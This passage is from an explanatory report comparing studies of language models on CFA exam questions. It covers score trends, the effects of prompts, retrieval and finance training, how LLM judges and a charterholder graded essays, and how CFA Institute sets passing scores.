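| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1 | 93.9 | 90.5 | – |

GPT-4o appears in the table four times, and its Level II score ranges from 59.5% to 76.7%. That 17-point spread is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same Level II exams, which was 19 to 23 points. Comparing GPT-4o's score from one study with a newer model's score from another could therefore greatly understate or overstate progress.

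The studies differed in several ways. The questions came from two publishers and from curriculum years between 2022 and 2025, which included the revisions to Levels I and III. Each team worded its prompts differently, and in some runs Shetty and colleagues had the model answer three or five times and kept the majority answer. OpenAI updated GPT-4o during this period, so the name covers more than one version. Each team used a different model as the main grader for the essays.

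Patel and colleagues could not remove these differences by reusing the old exams, because the questions from the first study remain unpublished and those from the second follow a curriculum that CFA Institute has since replaced. Instead, they ran ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the new exams alongside the reasoning models.

GPT-4's scores can be compared directly, because Callanan and colleagues had used the same version, from June 2023. When the prompt asked only for the letter, GPT-4 scored 73.3% at Level I on the new exams and 73.2% on the old ones. At Level II it scored 55.7% on the new exams and 57.4% on the old ones. ChatGPT's scores matched almost as well. These results suggest that the two sets of exams were about equally hard for these models, which is a little surprising because the new Level I exams have about half as many calculation questions.

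The scores no longer match when the prompt asks the model to reason first. GPT-4 scored 80.9% at Level I on the new exams and 74.0% on the old ones, and the gap was wider at Level II, 69.9% against 61.4%. The model version was the same, so the difference must come from the questions or the procedure. One possible cause is how the teams collected answers. Callanan and colleagues had the models return answers in a fixed structure and suspected that the letter sometimes came before the reasoning, which would mean the reasoning couldn't improve the answer.

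The same models scored much higher on the essay questions in the newer study. GPT-4o earned 46.2% of the marks in the study by Mahfouz and colleagues and 66.7% in the one by Patel and colleagues, who attribute the gain to newer exams and a newer version of GPT-4o. That can't fully explain it, because ChatGPT, an old model by then, gained even more, rising from 17.4% to 44.4%. The new essay questions may be easier, or the new grader, whose marks were not checked by a charterholder, may be more lenient.

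The best essay score rose 46 points, from 46.2% in 2024 to 92.0% in 2025. On the same questions with the same grader, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 25 points higher than GPT-4o. That is still a big improvement, but it is nearly half the apparent gain smaller. The multiple-choice trend depends much less on which scores are compared. At Level I, the best reasoning model beat GPT-4 by 16 to 24 points on the new exams, and by 23 or 24 points when 2025 scores are compared with 2023 ones.

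Results on the new exams are the closest thing to a single series, since every model faced the same questions and was asked to reason before answering. Out of 540 Level I questions, ChatGPT got 192 wrong, GPT-4 got 103, GPT-4o got 51, GPT-5 got 18 and Gemini 3.0 Pro got 16. Errors roughly halved from ChatGPT to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then fell by about two thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

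Level II looks different. Out of 176 questions the same five models got 91, 53, 46, 13 and 14 wrong. GPT-4o was hardly better than GPT-4 there, and nearly all of the later progress came with the reasoning models. At Level III, where the new set has 132 multiple-choice questions, the counts were 63, 45, 41, 33 and 26, a much slower decline. (Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 18 wrong, was the exception.)

### How much room is left

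Level I is now saturated as a benchmark, meaning that the top models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. At 97%, a model would miss about five of the 180 questions on a real exam. Among the six reasoning models in the 2025 comparison, the top four got 16, 18, 21 and 22 of the 540 Level I questions wrong, a spread of 1.1 percentage points. Differences this small can come from the choice of questions alone. If a model's true accuracy is p and the exam has n questions, its score will typically vary by about √(p(1 − p)/n) from one set of questions to another. With p = 0.97 and n = 540, that is 0.7 percentage points, so a swing of 1.4 points either way would be unremarkable.

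Level II is in nearly the same state. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 13, 13 and 14 of the 176 questions, and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 18. The same formula gives a typical variation of 2.0 points for a model at 92.6%, but the true figure is higher because four questions share each vignette, so a model that misreads one may lose several answers at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on different questions in 2026, both scored 93.9%.

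Some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. When people with finance training reviewed all 10,198 questions in Lin and colleagues' set, they corrected the answer key for 36 and revised the wording or options of another 221. Together these make up 2.5% of the set, close to the 3% of Level I questions that the best models miss. Not every flaw would mislead a model, and the 2025 comparison took its Level I questions from CFA Institute's own practice exams, which may well contain fewer flaws. Still, knowing finance is probably not enough to score 100%, and the highest achievable score at Level I can't be far above 98%.

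Level III multiple choice left more room for improvement in 2025. The six reasoning models missed between 18 and 34 of the 132 questions, a spread that chance doesn't easily explain. That room may be shrinking, since Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90% in the 2026 scores and GPT-5.6 Sol was less than a point behind. On the essays, the leading model is 8 points short of full marks. But when Shetty and colleagues had a human expert and a language model mark the same answers, the two scores for one of the tested models differed by 14 points, so it is uncertain how much room for improvement remains.

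Keeping only the questions that most models fail can separate the scores again. Lin and colleagues did this, which left 372 questions with full context, about a third of them from the risk exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6% on those and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.5%, although the two were less than a point apart on the whole full-context set. But a question that nearly every model gets wrong may be hard or may have a poor answer key, and this method selects for both. The scores are also unsuitable as a measure of knowledge, because 14 of the 17 models did worse on this subset than they would have by guessing.

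The full exams are still informative for smaller models. The 31 models in the main results of Stanishevskii and colleagues scored from 49% to 90% at Level I and from 33% to 92% at Level II. Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored from 57% to 86% at Level II, but their average scores on the older tests about company reports were within two points of each other. CFA scores could therefore still help a bank choose a cheap model to run on its own computers. In the full-context results from 2026, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 82.1%, 75.1% and 74.1%, about the same as GPT-4o, the leading model two years earlier.

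## How much do prompts, reference texts and finance training change the score?

The test set-up affects the scores of older and smaller models much more than those of the best models. Changing the prompt has shifted some small models' scores by more than 20 points. For the leading reasoning models, it shifts scores by about two points at most on multiple-choice questions, but by as much as 13 on essays. Reference texts and finance training have raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

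### Asking for the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting changed scores only slightly in the first CFA study. When Callanan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason before answering, its score rose from 73.2% to 74.0% at Level I and from 57.4% to 61.4% at Level II. ChatGPT's scores changed by less than a point.

To find out why, the team looked at the Level I questions that a model got right without the instruction and wrong with it. In about half of them, the model lacked the necessary knowledge. The team argues that a model that answers at once makes an educated guess, with at least a one-in-three chance of being right, while a model that writes down a wrong assumption builds on it. The exam format probably makes this worse, because the wrong options match likely mistakes and a wrong formula often leads straight to one of them.

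In the rerun by Patel and colleagues, however, the same instruction raised GPT-4's score by 7.6 points at Level I and 14.2 at Level II, and ChatGPT's by about five at each level. The most likely reason for the difference is the first study's answer format, which may have led the models to pick a letter before reasoning. Mahfouz and colleagues found that open models often stated an answer first and then justified it.

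Reasoning models already work through problems step by step, so telling them to do so adds little. With that instruction, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.6 points lower at Level I, 1.2 lower at Level II and 1.5 lower on the Level III multiple-choice questions. Each drop amounts to two or three questions, and Grok 4 gained about a point at Levels I and II, so there is no good evidence that the instruction lowers scores.

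Essay scores, however, rose for five of the six reasoning models, by nine points for Grok 4 and by 5.4 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, and stayed the same for GPT-5. Besides calling for different reasoning, the two essay prompts ask for different output. One asks for "a clear, direct answer", while the other tells the model to include its thinking, so the grader can give partial credit for the working. Some of the gain may also come from LLM judges' tendency to give longer answers higher scores.

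Small models depend much more on the prompt. *FinCoT* (Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models on 1,032 CFA-style questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 52.8% to 77.8% when prompted to think step by step. The paper's own method adds "blueprints", text flow charts that show how an expert would approach problems in each topic. With these, Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not trained to follow instructions, rose from 63.2% to 80.5%.

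The experts' knowledge probably accounts for little of that rise. A prompt that only told the model to separate its reasoning from its answer raised the score to 78.5%. When the team tried the blueprints one topic at a time, apparently on the whole question set, the scores ranged from 78.9% to 80.7%. The economics flow chart alone was nearly as useful as all nine charts together. The blueprints lowered the score of the reasoning version of the same model by a point, from 88.2% with no help.

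### Worked examples and repeated attempts

A few-shot prompt puts several solved questions before the real one. Callanan and colleagues used examples that showed only the question and the correct letter. Two examples raised ChatGPT's Level I score from 58.8% to 63.0%, and adding more did not raise it further. GPT-4 gained at most 1.4 points at Level I and 4.5 at Level II.

More examples can also lower scores. When Mahfouz and colleagues went from one worked example to five, Meta's LLaMA 3 70B rose from 68.3% to 74.3% at Level I but fell from 58.0% to 45.3% at Level II. GPT-4 Turbo lost 8.5 points at Level II. Each Level II example presumably includes its own vignette, so five of them would put several pages about other companies before the case being tested. The same team found that randomness hurts weaker models more. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered LLaMA 3 70B's Level I score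 by six points and GPT-4o's by about one.

In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the tester takes the most common letter. This makes the answer the model already favors more likely to be the final one. If the model has a 60% chance of picking the right letter on each of five independent attempts, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40% and every wrong attempt picks the same distractor, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Essays have no letter to vote on, so Shetty and colleagues had each model rate its own answers from 0 to 10 and submitted the one it rated highest.

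The study also tested Self-Discover, a prompt that tells the model to plan before answering. The model chooses the kinds of reasoning the question needs, such as calculation or comparing the options, adapts them to the case, carries out the plan and checks the result. The table gives average scores on Level III questions across the 23 models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each model counted equally.

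| Prompt | Multiple choice (%) | Seconds | Cost ($) | Essays (%) | Seconds | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 61.8 | 6.0 | 0.26 | 57.4 | 15.2 | 0.39 |
| Self-Discover | 68.6 | 14.9 | 0.69 | 46.3 | 25.3 | 0.70 |
| Chain-of-thought, three attempts | 69.1 | 37.9 | 1.70 | 60.4 | 69.8 | 2.09 |
| Chain-of-thought, five attempts | 69.6 | 63.1 | 2.84 | 61.0 | 130.5 | 3.39 |

Voting over five chain-of-thought attempts scored 7.8 points higher on multiple choice than one zero-shot answer, at 11 times the cost. Going from three attempts to five added only half a point and raised the cost by two thirds. Self-Discover, another prompting method, gained 6.8 points over zero-shot at under three times the cost. The comparison didn't include one chain-of-thought attempt without voting, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from voting.

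The strongest models also had little to gain, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions right zero-shot and 75.0% with three attempts, a difference of one question. On the essays, Self-Discover cut the average by 11 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.7% with it, against 75.2% with three chain-of-thought attempts. Shetty and colleagues suspect that elaborate planning doesn't suit answers that have to match a precise marking guide.

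Testing a model on an exam costs little. Mahfouz and colleagues spent $53 on GPT-4o to get five answers to each of 1,164 questions, or about one cent an answer at 2024 prices. They spent $211 on Claude 3 Opus. An elevenfold increase in cost starts to matter when a firm handles millions of requests a day.

### Giving the model the textbook

Many wrong answers come from missing knowledge, so an obvious remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Yao and colleagues did this with the official CFA curriculum for the year of each mock exam.

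1. It converts the curriculum to plain text, keeping formulas and tables, and cuts it into overlapping segments, stored separately for each level and topic. It turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The model reads the question and the options and writes a search query, consisting of a summary of up to 50 words and five to ten keywords.
3. The search program compares the query with the segments for that topic and returns the five closest.
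4. The model receives the question again, now with the five segments, and answers it.

The second step is there because exam questions and textbooks use different words. For the earlier Corran Tools item, a good query would name free cash flow to equity and constant growth, and leave out the workshop equipment. The third step searches only the right topic, which gives the system some help it wouldn't have at work, where questions don't come with topic labels.

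Mahfouz and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with textbooks from AnalystPrep, which also wrote their mock exams. The textbooks consist of short "posts", and AnalystPrep links each multiple-choice question to the post that should help answer it, so the team could skip the search and give the model that post directly. The table shows how many points each approach added, with the official curriculum for the OpenAI models and the linked post for LLaMA 3. The Level III figures cover only multiple-choice questions.

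| Level | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| II | +0.9 | +2.0 | +4.5 | −4.9 | +3.4 |
| III | +4.5 | +8.6 | +5.5 | −10.9 | +1.1 |

The OpenAI models gained most at Level III, while the LLaMA models gained most at Level I. LLaMA 3 70B scored only 77.6% at Level I even when given the right post, so the passages clearly don't just contain the answers.

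At Level I, part of the explanation is that o1 already scored 94.8% and had little room to improve. GPT-4o had more room, but it got 193 of the 900 questions wrong without the curriculum and gained only eight with it. AnalystPrep wrote both the textbook and the questions in the LLaMA test, and CFA Institute wrote both the curriculum and the exams in the other, so shared authorship probably doesn't explain why the results differ. The form of the text is probably more important. A post linked to a question is close to a study note for it, while the official curriculum explains a subject at length, and five segments of it may not include the rule needed to answer the question.

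At Level III, the strength of the models is a better explanation. Both LLaMA models had the relevant theory but mostly failed to apply it to the case, and the extra text seems to have distracted the smaller one. The stronger o1 gained 19 questions out of 220, 12 of them in portfolio management. Poor searching also plays a part when there is no linked post to rely on. The better of the two search programs that Mahfouz and colleagues tried ranked the linked post first for 41% of Level I questions but only 18% at Level III.

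The LLaMA results at Level III are noisy. The scores with search at this level are all multiples of 2.5%, which implies a test of about 40 questions. LLaMA 3 70B scored from 39% to 57%, depending on the search program and the number of passages.

The effect of retrieval also depends on the type of question. In the study by Yao and colleagues, retrieval raised all three models' accuracy on conceptual questions by two or three points. On the 374 calculation questions, it led GPT-4o to get 11 fewer right and o3-mini to get 11 more right.

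Reference material can change many answers while changing the overall score only slightly. Lin and colleagues gave models financial formulas, written as short program functions, and tracked the effect on each of 10,198 questions. The functions corrected 505 of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers but made 538 right ones wrong. For GPT-4o the counts were 427 and 557. A filter in the GPT-4o set-up classified 69% of the questions as having no relevant function, and adding functions to those questions anyway lowered accuracy.

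The team then trained a simple classifier to decide, from the question and the model's first attempt, when to look for formulas. On 5,088 questions it had not seen, the classifier called for a search 8% of the time and raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 71.2%, a net gain of 20 questions.

Yao and colleagues' Level II scores don't support their suggestion that better retrieval may do more than a bigger model. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5% to 60.5%, while o3-mini scored 79.8% without any reference texts and cost less ($1.10 per million tokens in March 2025, against $2.50 for GPT-4o). The more expensive o1, at $15 per million tokens, scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o.

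### Training on finance

Developers can also build financial knowledge into a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples. The results on CFA questions have mostly been disappointing. Palmyra-fin, a finance model from the company Writer, scored 63.4% overall in the Level III test by Shetty and colleagues, nearly 16 points behind o4-mini. When all the models wrote essays under the same prompt, the LLM judge gave only the small Llama 3.1 8B a lower mark than Palmyra-fin. *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* (2024) had already reported that finance-trained models gained less than expected on Level I and II questions. Dai and colleagues also found that general-purpose models did best overall and finance models worst.

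Lin and colleagues tested five finance models in 2026. The best, ODA-Fin-RL-8B, answered 68.1% of the full question set correctly, compared with 85.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison is a little unfair because finance models tend to be small. ODA-Fin-RL-8B has about eight billion parameters, and it came within 1.1 points of GPT-4o.

A fairer test compares a finance model with the model its developer started from. Nitarach and colleagues report the figures needed to do this for three models.

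| Finance model | Starting model | Question only: finance / starting (%) | Step-by-step prompt: finance / starting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.7 / 69.7 | 75.2 / 75.7 |
| DianJin-R1 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.4 / 69.7 | 67.7 / 75.7 |
| Fin-o1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 79.7 / 74.4 | 79.4 / 82.4 |

Finance training helped two of the three models when they were given only the question, but none when they were given the step-by-step prompt. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode brought its score to 88.2%, well above that of any finance model.

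One reason for such results is that training on new material can overwrite old abilities. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, measured this on finance questions, some of them CFA-style. Their training data came partly from CFA curriculum and exam-preparation books, which a language model had turned into questions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 4.0 points.

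They then changed the training objective, giving a fifth of the weight to reproducing the new answers and the rest to staying close to the outputs of a frozen copy of the original model. The models scored 1.0 to 2.8 points higher than they had before training. Averaging the parameters of a fine-tuned model with those of the original raised the score by 0.9 points. Switching to a stronger general model usually raises the score far more than either method.

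### What the score belongs to

A CFA score depends on both the model and its set-up, and for small models the set-up can change the ranking. DianJin-R1 beats Fin-R1 by almost 13 points when the prompt contains only the question, but Fin-R1 wins by more than seven when the models are told to think step by step. A bank that compared the two with a single prompt could easily pick the wrong one. Among the top reasoning models, a change of prompt is enough to erase a lead of a point or two on multiple choice, and it may erase even a five-point lead on the essays.

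Trying several prompts and reporting the best result only partly solves the problem, because this selects lucky runs as well as good prompts. Lin and colleagues avoided this with their classifier by choosing its settings on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another.

Adding reference texts changes the task as well as the score. The model no longer has to recall the curriculum, as a candidate does in the exam room, but it has to find the right passage before applying it, which is closer to how an analyst works. A closed-book score is therefore the right one to compare with human candidates' results, while an open-book score is more useful to a firm that plans to connect the model to its own documents.

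## How are the essay answers graded, and can the grades be trusted?

Grading an essay answer, unlike a multiple-choice one, requires judging whether its content matches the points in the marking guide. In published tests of Level III, a language model has usually done the grading, sometimes alongside a charterholder. When a language model and a charterholder graded the same answers, their average grades differed by more than five percentage points, and they ranked the leading models differently. Essay scores can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but they can't reliably rank the leaders.

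### Marking a three-point question

In this invented vignette, a 68-year-old retired teacher has a $1.2 million portfolio and no pension. She withdraws $84,000 a year from the portfolio to live on, and next year she will need another $200,000 for a house. She tells her adviser that she enjoys taking risks in the stock market. The candidate must say whether her ability to take risk is above or below average and give two reasons.

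The reference answer is that the investor's ability to take risk is "below average", because she spends 7% of the portfolio each year (84,000 / 1,200,000), has no other income, and has a large payment due soon. Her enjoyment of risk does not count as a reason, because it concerns her willingness to take risk, not her ability. The marking guide, or rubric, gives one point for "below average" and one for each valid reason, up to two. Graders award only whole points, so an answer can score 0, 1, 2 or 3.

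Suppose a model answers, "Below average. She has no pension, and she needs a lot of money from her portfolio." It clearly earns the first two points. "A lot of money" is close to the reference answer for the third, but it doesn't compare her spending with the size of the portfolio, so a strict grader would give two points and a generous one three. The mock exam that Shetty and colleagues used has 149 essay points, so eight decisions like this going the same way would move a model's score by more than five percentage points.

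CFA Institute expects its graders to disagree on essay answers. According to its *The CFA® Program Where theory meets practice*, each team of charterholders marks a single question or part of one. The team leaders first test the draft rubric on a large sample of real answers and revise it to credit every valid response. CFA Institute's *CFA Exam Graders* adds that graders spend the first one or two days of a seven-day session on training and calibration. After the first round, a different grader re-marks all the essays of roughly the middle 30% of candidates, those near the pass mark. A third round settles any disagreements between the two graders. The language model studies used at most one human grader and had no second round.

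### Three ways to mark a model's essays

| | Mahfouz and colleagues | Shetty and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4o proposed marks and a charterholder checked them | GPT-4.1 and a charterholder each marked the same answers | o4-mini alone |
| What the LLM judge received besides the answer | Rubric and explanation of the correct answer | Rubric, reference answer, case and question | Rubric, reference answer, case and question |
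| Partial credit | No instruction beyond the rubric | Only where the rubric spells it out | Follow the rubric, but also weigh reasoning and clarity |

Checking suggested marks is quicker than marking from scratch, but a charterholder who sees a suggested mark first may tend to accept it. Mahfouz and colleagues don't report how many marks their charterholder changed, so it is hard to know how much the final marks reflect human judgement.

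The instructions on partial credit can also change a mark. One question printed by Patel and colleagues asked GPT-5 to calculate carried interest, the share of a private equity fund's profits that goes to its manager. The rubric offers three points and doesn't mention partial credit. GPT-5 answered $32 million instead of $16 million, and o4-mini gave it one point, partly because it judged the reasoning somewhat relevant. The prompt that Shetty and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 rules out points for method unless the rubric allows them, so under that prompt the same answer should have earned nothing.

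The reference answer to that question may be wrong. It starts from a total return of $240 million, but in the printed case the fund turns $200 million into $500 million and pays $40 million in fees, which leaves a profit of $260 million. GPT-5 used the $260 million figure. It also applied the 8% annual hurdle, the return investors must earn before the manager shares in profits, only to capital that investors had not yet got back, which is a defensible reading. CFA Institute's teams can correct a rubric when good answers conflict with it, but an LLM judge told to follow the rubric exactly will repeat any rubric error in its scores.

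### The same 989 answers, marked twice

Shetty and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of a human grader and an LLM grader on CFA essays. Each of the 23 models they tested answered 43 questions, and both graders marked every answer. The table shows results for seven of the models and the averages for all 23.

| Model | GPT-4.1's mark (%) | Charterholder's mark (%) | Difference (points) | Questions with identical marks (%) |
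|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.2 | 79.9 | −3.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 | 78.5 | −2.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 81.9 | +5.4 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 | 83.2 | +8.0 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8 | 77.9 | +10.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.1 | 64.4 | +3.3 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4 | 68.5 | +14.1 | 67.4 |
| Average of 23 models | 62.8 | 68.4 | +5.6 | 70.4 |

The charterholder graded 20 of the 23 models more generously than GPT-4.1 did. The differences for the individual models average +5.2, slightly less than the published average of +5.6. The two graders ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of about 0.91, and had the same top four in a different order. GPT-4.1 ranked o4-mini first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth, while the charterholder ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and o4-mini third. With the charterholder's marks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would also lead o4-mini on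 the whole exam, by 79.9% to 77.4%.

The two graders gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet identical marks on 35 of the 43 questions, so the ten-point difference between their scores comes entirely from the other eight.

The data are too noisy to show whether GPT-4.1 marked some models more harshly than others. For a typical model, the difference between the human and GPT-4.1 marks has a variance of 1.34 from question to question. If the questions are independent, the total difference over 43 questions has a standard deviation of √(43 × 1.34), or about 7.6 points out of 149, which is 5.1 percentage points. The gaps for the 23 models have a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so uneven marking of individual questions is enough to explain why they differ. The overall tendency towards higher human marks is harder to attribute to chance, but all the models answered the same questions, so a generous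 human reading of a few rubrics could have raised most of their marks together.

With only one charterholder, the study can show that a person and an LLM judge differ, and in which direction, but not which of them is right or whether a second charterholder would have agreed with the first. The two gave identical marks on 70.4% of answers, but some of that agreement could be luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. If every mark were all or nothing and each grader gave full marks 65% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of answers, and kappa would be only 0.35. Real marks include partial credit, which lowers chance agreement, so the true kappa is probably higher, but the study doesn't report one.

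Other tests had several human graders. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, used two experts and several LLM judges to decide whether answers met each rubric item. The judges included o4-mini and GPT-4.1, the models that marked the CFA essays. Their average agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.60 and 0.61, compared with 0.59 between the two experts. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience checked rubric items in finance reports. They agreed with one another 81% of the time and with the LLM judges 85% of the time. *ICBCBench* (2026), which also tests models on long financial reports, found that two experts' scores for the same report differed by 15 points on average, while the LLM judges' scores differed from the experts' by 12.

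By this standard, a gap of five or six points between one charterholder and one LLM judge is unremarkable. Experts can agree more closely, however. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, human graders' scores correlated at 0.965 with a lead expert's, while the LLM judge's correlation with expert grades was only 0.627 with a rubric and 0.204 without one. Short answers with clear rubrics, like those in the CFA exam, should be easier for a judge to grade than a financial model in a spreadsheet, but nobody has measured how closely two charterholders agree when grading LLMs' CFA essays.

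Shetty and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why GPT-4.1 gave lower marks. Their prompt told it to be a "strict" grader and follow the rubric exactly, and the reference answers were mostly shorter than the models' answers. The first reason is more convincing. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also found LLM judges stricter than expert annotators about whether an answer met a rubric item, probably because the judges treated partly met items differently. The second is less clear, since a long answer can contain everything in a short reference answer. Re-marking the answers with a milder prompt would have tested the first reason directly.

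### Do LLM judges favour long answers?

Patel and colleagues warn that their essay scores may be too high because LLM judges tend to give longer answers higher marks, even when the extra words add nothing. In the direct comparison, the charterholder usually marked higher than the judge, the opposite of what you would expect if the bias had inflated the scores. The judge could still be biased toward long answers, because it could be strict overall but less strict with those.

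Recent evidence on length bias is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found almost no effect of length, with a bias score of 0.010 or lower for every judge. Studies from around 2023 had found effects about ten times larger. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and found that two Gemini models and a Llama model tended to prefer the padded version, while Claude marked it down. In both tests, the judges chose the better of two answers without an official answer to check them against.

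Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested something closer to exam marking, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote answers and marked both their own and each other's. Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT's but scored about the same, 87.5% against 86.8%. Longer answers to the same question did tend to score higher, which Lin attributes to their covering more of the rubric. Neither model favoured its own answers.

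Lin also removed parts of the marking material on half of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference if the judges still had the official answer. Without either, scores rose by 7.4 percentage points and the judges agreed much less. The judges in all three CFA studies had the official answer or an explanation of it, so they worked under conditions like those in which Lin's judges agreed more. But no human marked the Taiwanese answers, so the experiment shows that LLM judges can be consistent but not whether they give the marks an examiner would.

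The CFA results don't suggest that judges favour models from their own company. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored its own answers 14.1 points lower than the charterholder did, the largest shortfall for any model. On average, it scored the six OpenAI models that Shetty and colleagues tested 4.6 points lower than the charterholder did, compared with 5.4 points lower for the other 17 models.

Human graders may reward length too. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores on one set of essays had a 0.71 correlation with word count, and the LLM grader appeared to follow the rubric more closely. On another set, the LLM's scores correlated more strongly with length than the human scores did (0.33 against 0.18). The LLM graders also tended to give lower scores than people, as GPT-4.1 did when grading the CFA essays.

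Longer answers can still score higher even if the judge has no preference for length. CFA Institute's graders advise that a few short sentences usually earn full credit and that extra material can lose marks. The real graders read only as many reasons as the question asks for, but none of the three studies' grading prompts includes this rule. A model that lists five reasons when asked for two could therefore earn full marks when only the last two are right.

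### Why GPT-4o scored 46% in one study and 67% in another

GPT-4o earned 46.2% of the essay marks in Mahfouz et al. (2024) and 66.7% in Patel et al. (2025). The two tests differed in at least six ways.

| | Mahfouz and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Two AnalystPrep mock exams | Three newer AnalystPrep mock exams |
| Curriculum | 2023 | 2025, with specialised pathways |
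| Version of GPT-4o | Not stated | August 2024 |
| Prompt | Step by step, with one worked example | Step by step, with no example |
| Grader | GPT-4o, checked by a charterholder | o4-mini |
| Reported score | Median of the averages from five runs | Average over runs |

The prompt is probably not the main cause of the higher scores in the newer study. The two studies' instructions are nearly identical apart from the worked example, and GPT-4o still scored 62.8% in the newer study when the prompt asked for a direct answer. A better version of GPT-4o can't be the main cause either, because the much older ChatGPT gained 27 points.

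The multiple-choice scores don't depend on a grader, so they give a rough idea of how much easier the newer exams were. Between the two studies, GPT-4o's score on the Level III multiple-choice questions rose by 5.5 points and ChatGPT's by 8.1. If the essay questions became easier by the same amount, about 15 points of GPT-4o's essay gain and 19 of ChatGPT's remain unexplained. The essay questions may have become easier than the multiple-choice ones, their rubrics may have become more generous, or o4-mini may be a more lenient grader than GPT-4o was with a charterholder checking its grades.

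The third study, by Shetty and colleagues, makes it less likely that lenient grading by o4-mini explains the whole rise. It also used AnalystPrep questions that cover the new pathways, and its charterholder gave GPT-4o 64.4%, close to the mark o4-mini gave it in the newer study. However, the exam was different, and GPT-4o had three attempts at each question. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the questions and rubrics caused the rise.

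To tell whether the rise in GPT-4o's score came from the questions or the grader, someone would have to grade both sets of answers with both methods. If o4-mini graded the 2024 answers and again gave GPT-4o about 46%, the newer questions or rubrics would be the likely cause. A score in the sixties would suggest that the grader was the cause.

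## What does it mean to say that a model passed?

To pass, a model must reach the minimum passing score, which CFA Institute does not publish as a percentage of correct answers. Researchers who report that a model passed have therefore compared its score with an estimate. The estimates come from candidates' posts on an internet forum and from a preparation website, and they differ enough to change the result for several models, though not for the best ones.

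The 50% pass rate that CFA Institute (2026) announced for Level III in February is the share of candidates who passed, not the score required to pass.

### How CFA Institute sets the line

Since 1996 the institute has used the modified Angoff method, which is common among professional certification bodies. According to CFA Institute's *Where theory meets practice*, a large group of charterholders goes through an entire exam, and each member estimates how a "just-qualified candidate", someone barely fit to practise, would do on each question. They do this three times. Before the second round they see data on the individual questions and discuss their first estimates, and before the third they learn how the real candidates did overall.

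Suppose an exam had five questions, and the panel expected 90 out of 100 just-qualified candidates to get the first one right, and 75, 65, 55 and 40 to get the others right. A just-qualified candidate would average 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.55 + 0.40 = 3.25 correct answers, so the panel would set the passing score at about 65%. An exam with harder questions would have a lower passing score.

The workshop produces a range of scores, and the institute's Board of Governors then votes on the exact score. Callanan and colleagues mention 2011 standards that guide this decision, probably CFA Institute's *Guiding Principles for Setting the CFA Examination Minimum Passing Score* (2011). The principles call for fairness, expertise, transparency and consistency, but don't specify a numerical passing score.

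According to CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results*, the institute needs a new workshop only when the exam or the candidates change significantly, as in 2021, when the exams moved to computers and became shorter. Otherwise it uses equating, a statistical procedure that adjusts the passing score to the difficulty of each version, so a candidate who gets an easier version needs more correct answers to pass. Everyone who reaches the standard passes, regardless of how other candidates do.

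Since February 2025, candidates have also received a scale score, which runs from 1000 to 1900 at Level I, with 1600 needed to pass. Levels II and III use the same scale moved up by 1000 and 2000. The scale is not a percentage, so although the pass mark is two thirds of the way up the range, this does not mean that 67% of the answers must be right. The institute does not disclose the number of correct answers, so nobody outside it can convert a model's 83 out of 88 into a scale score.

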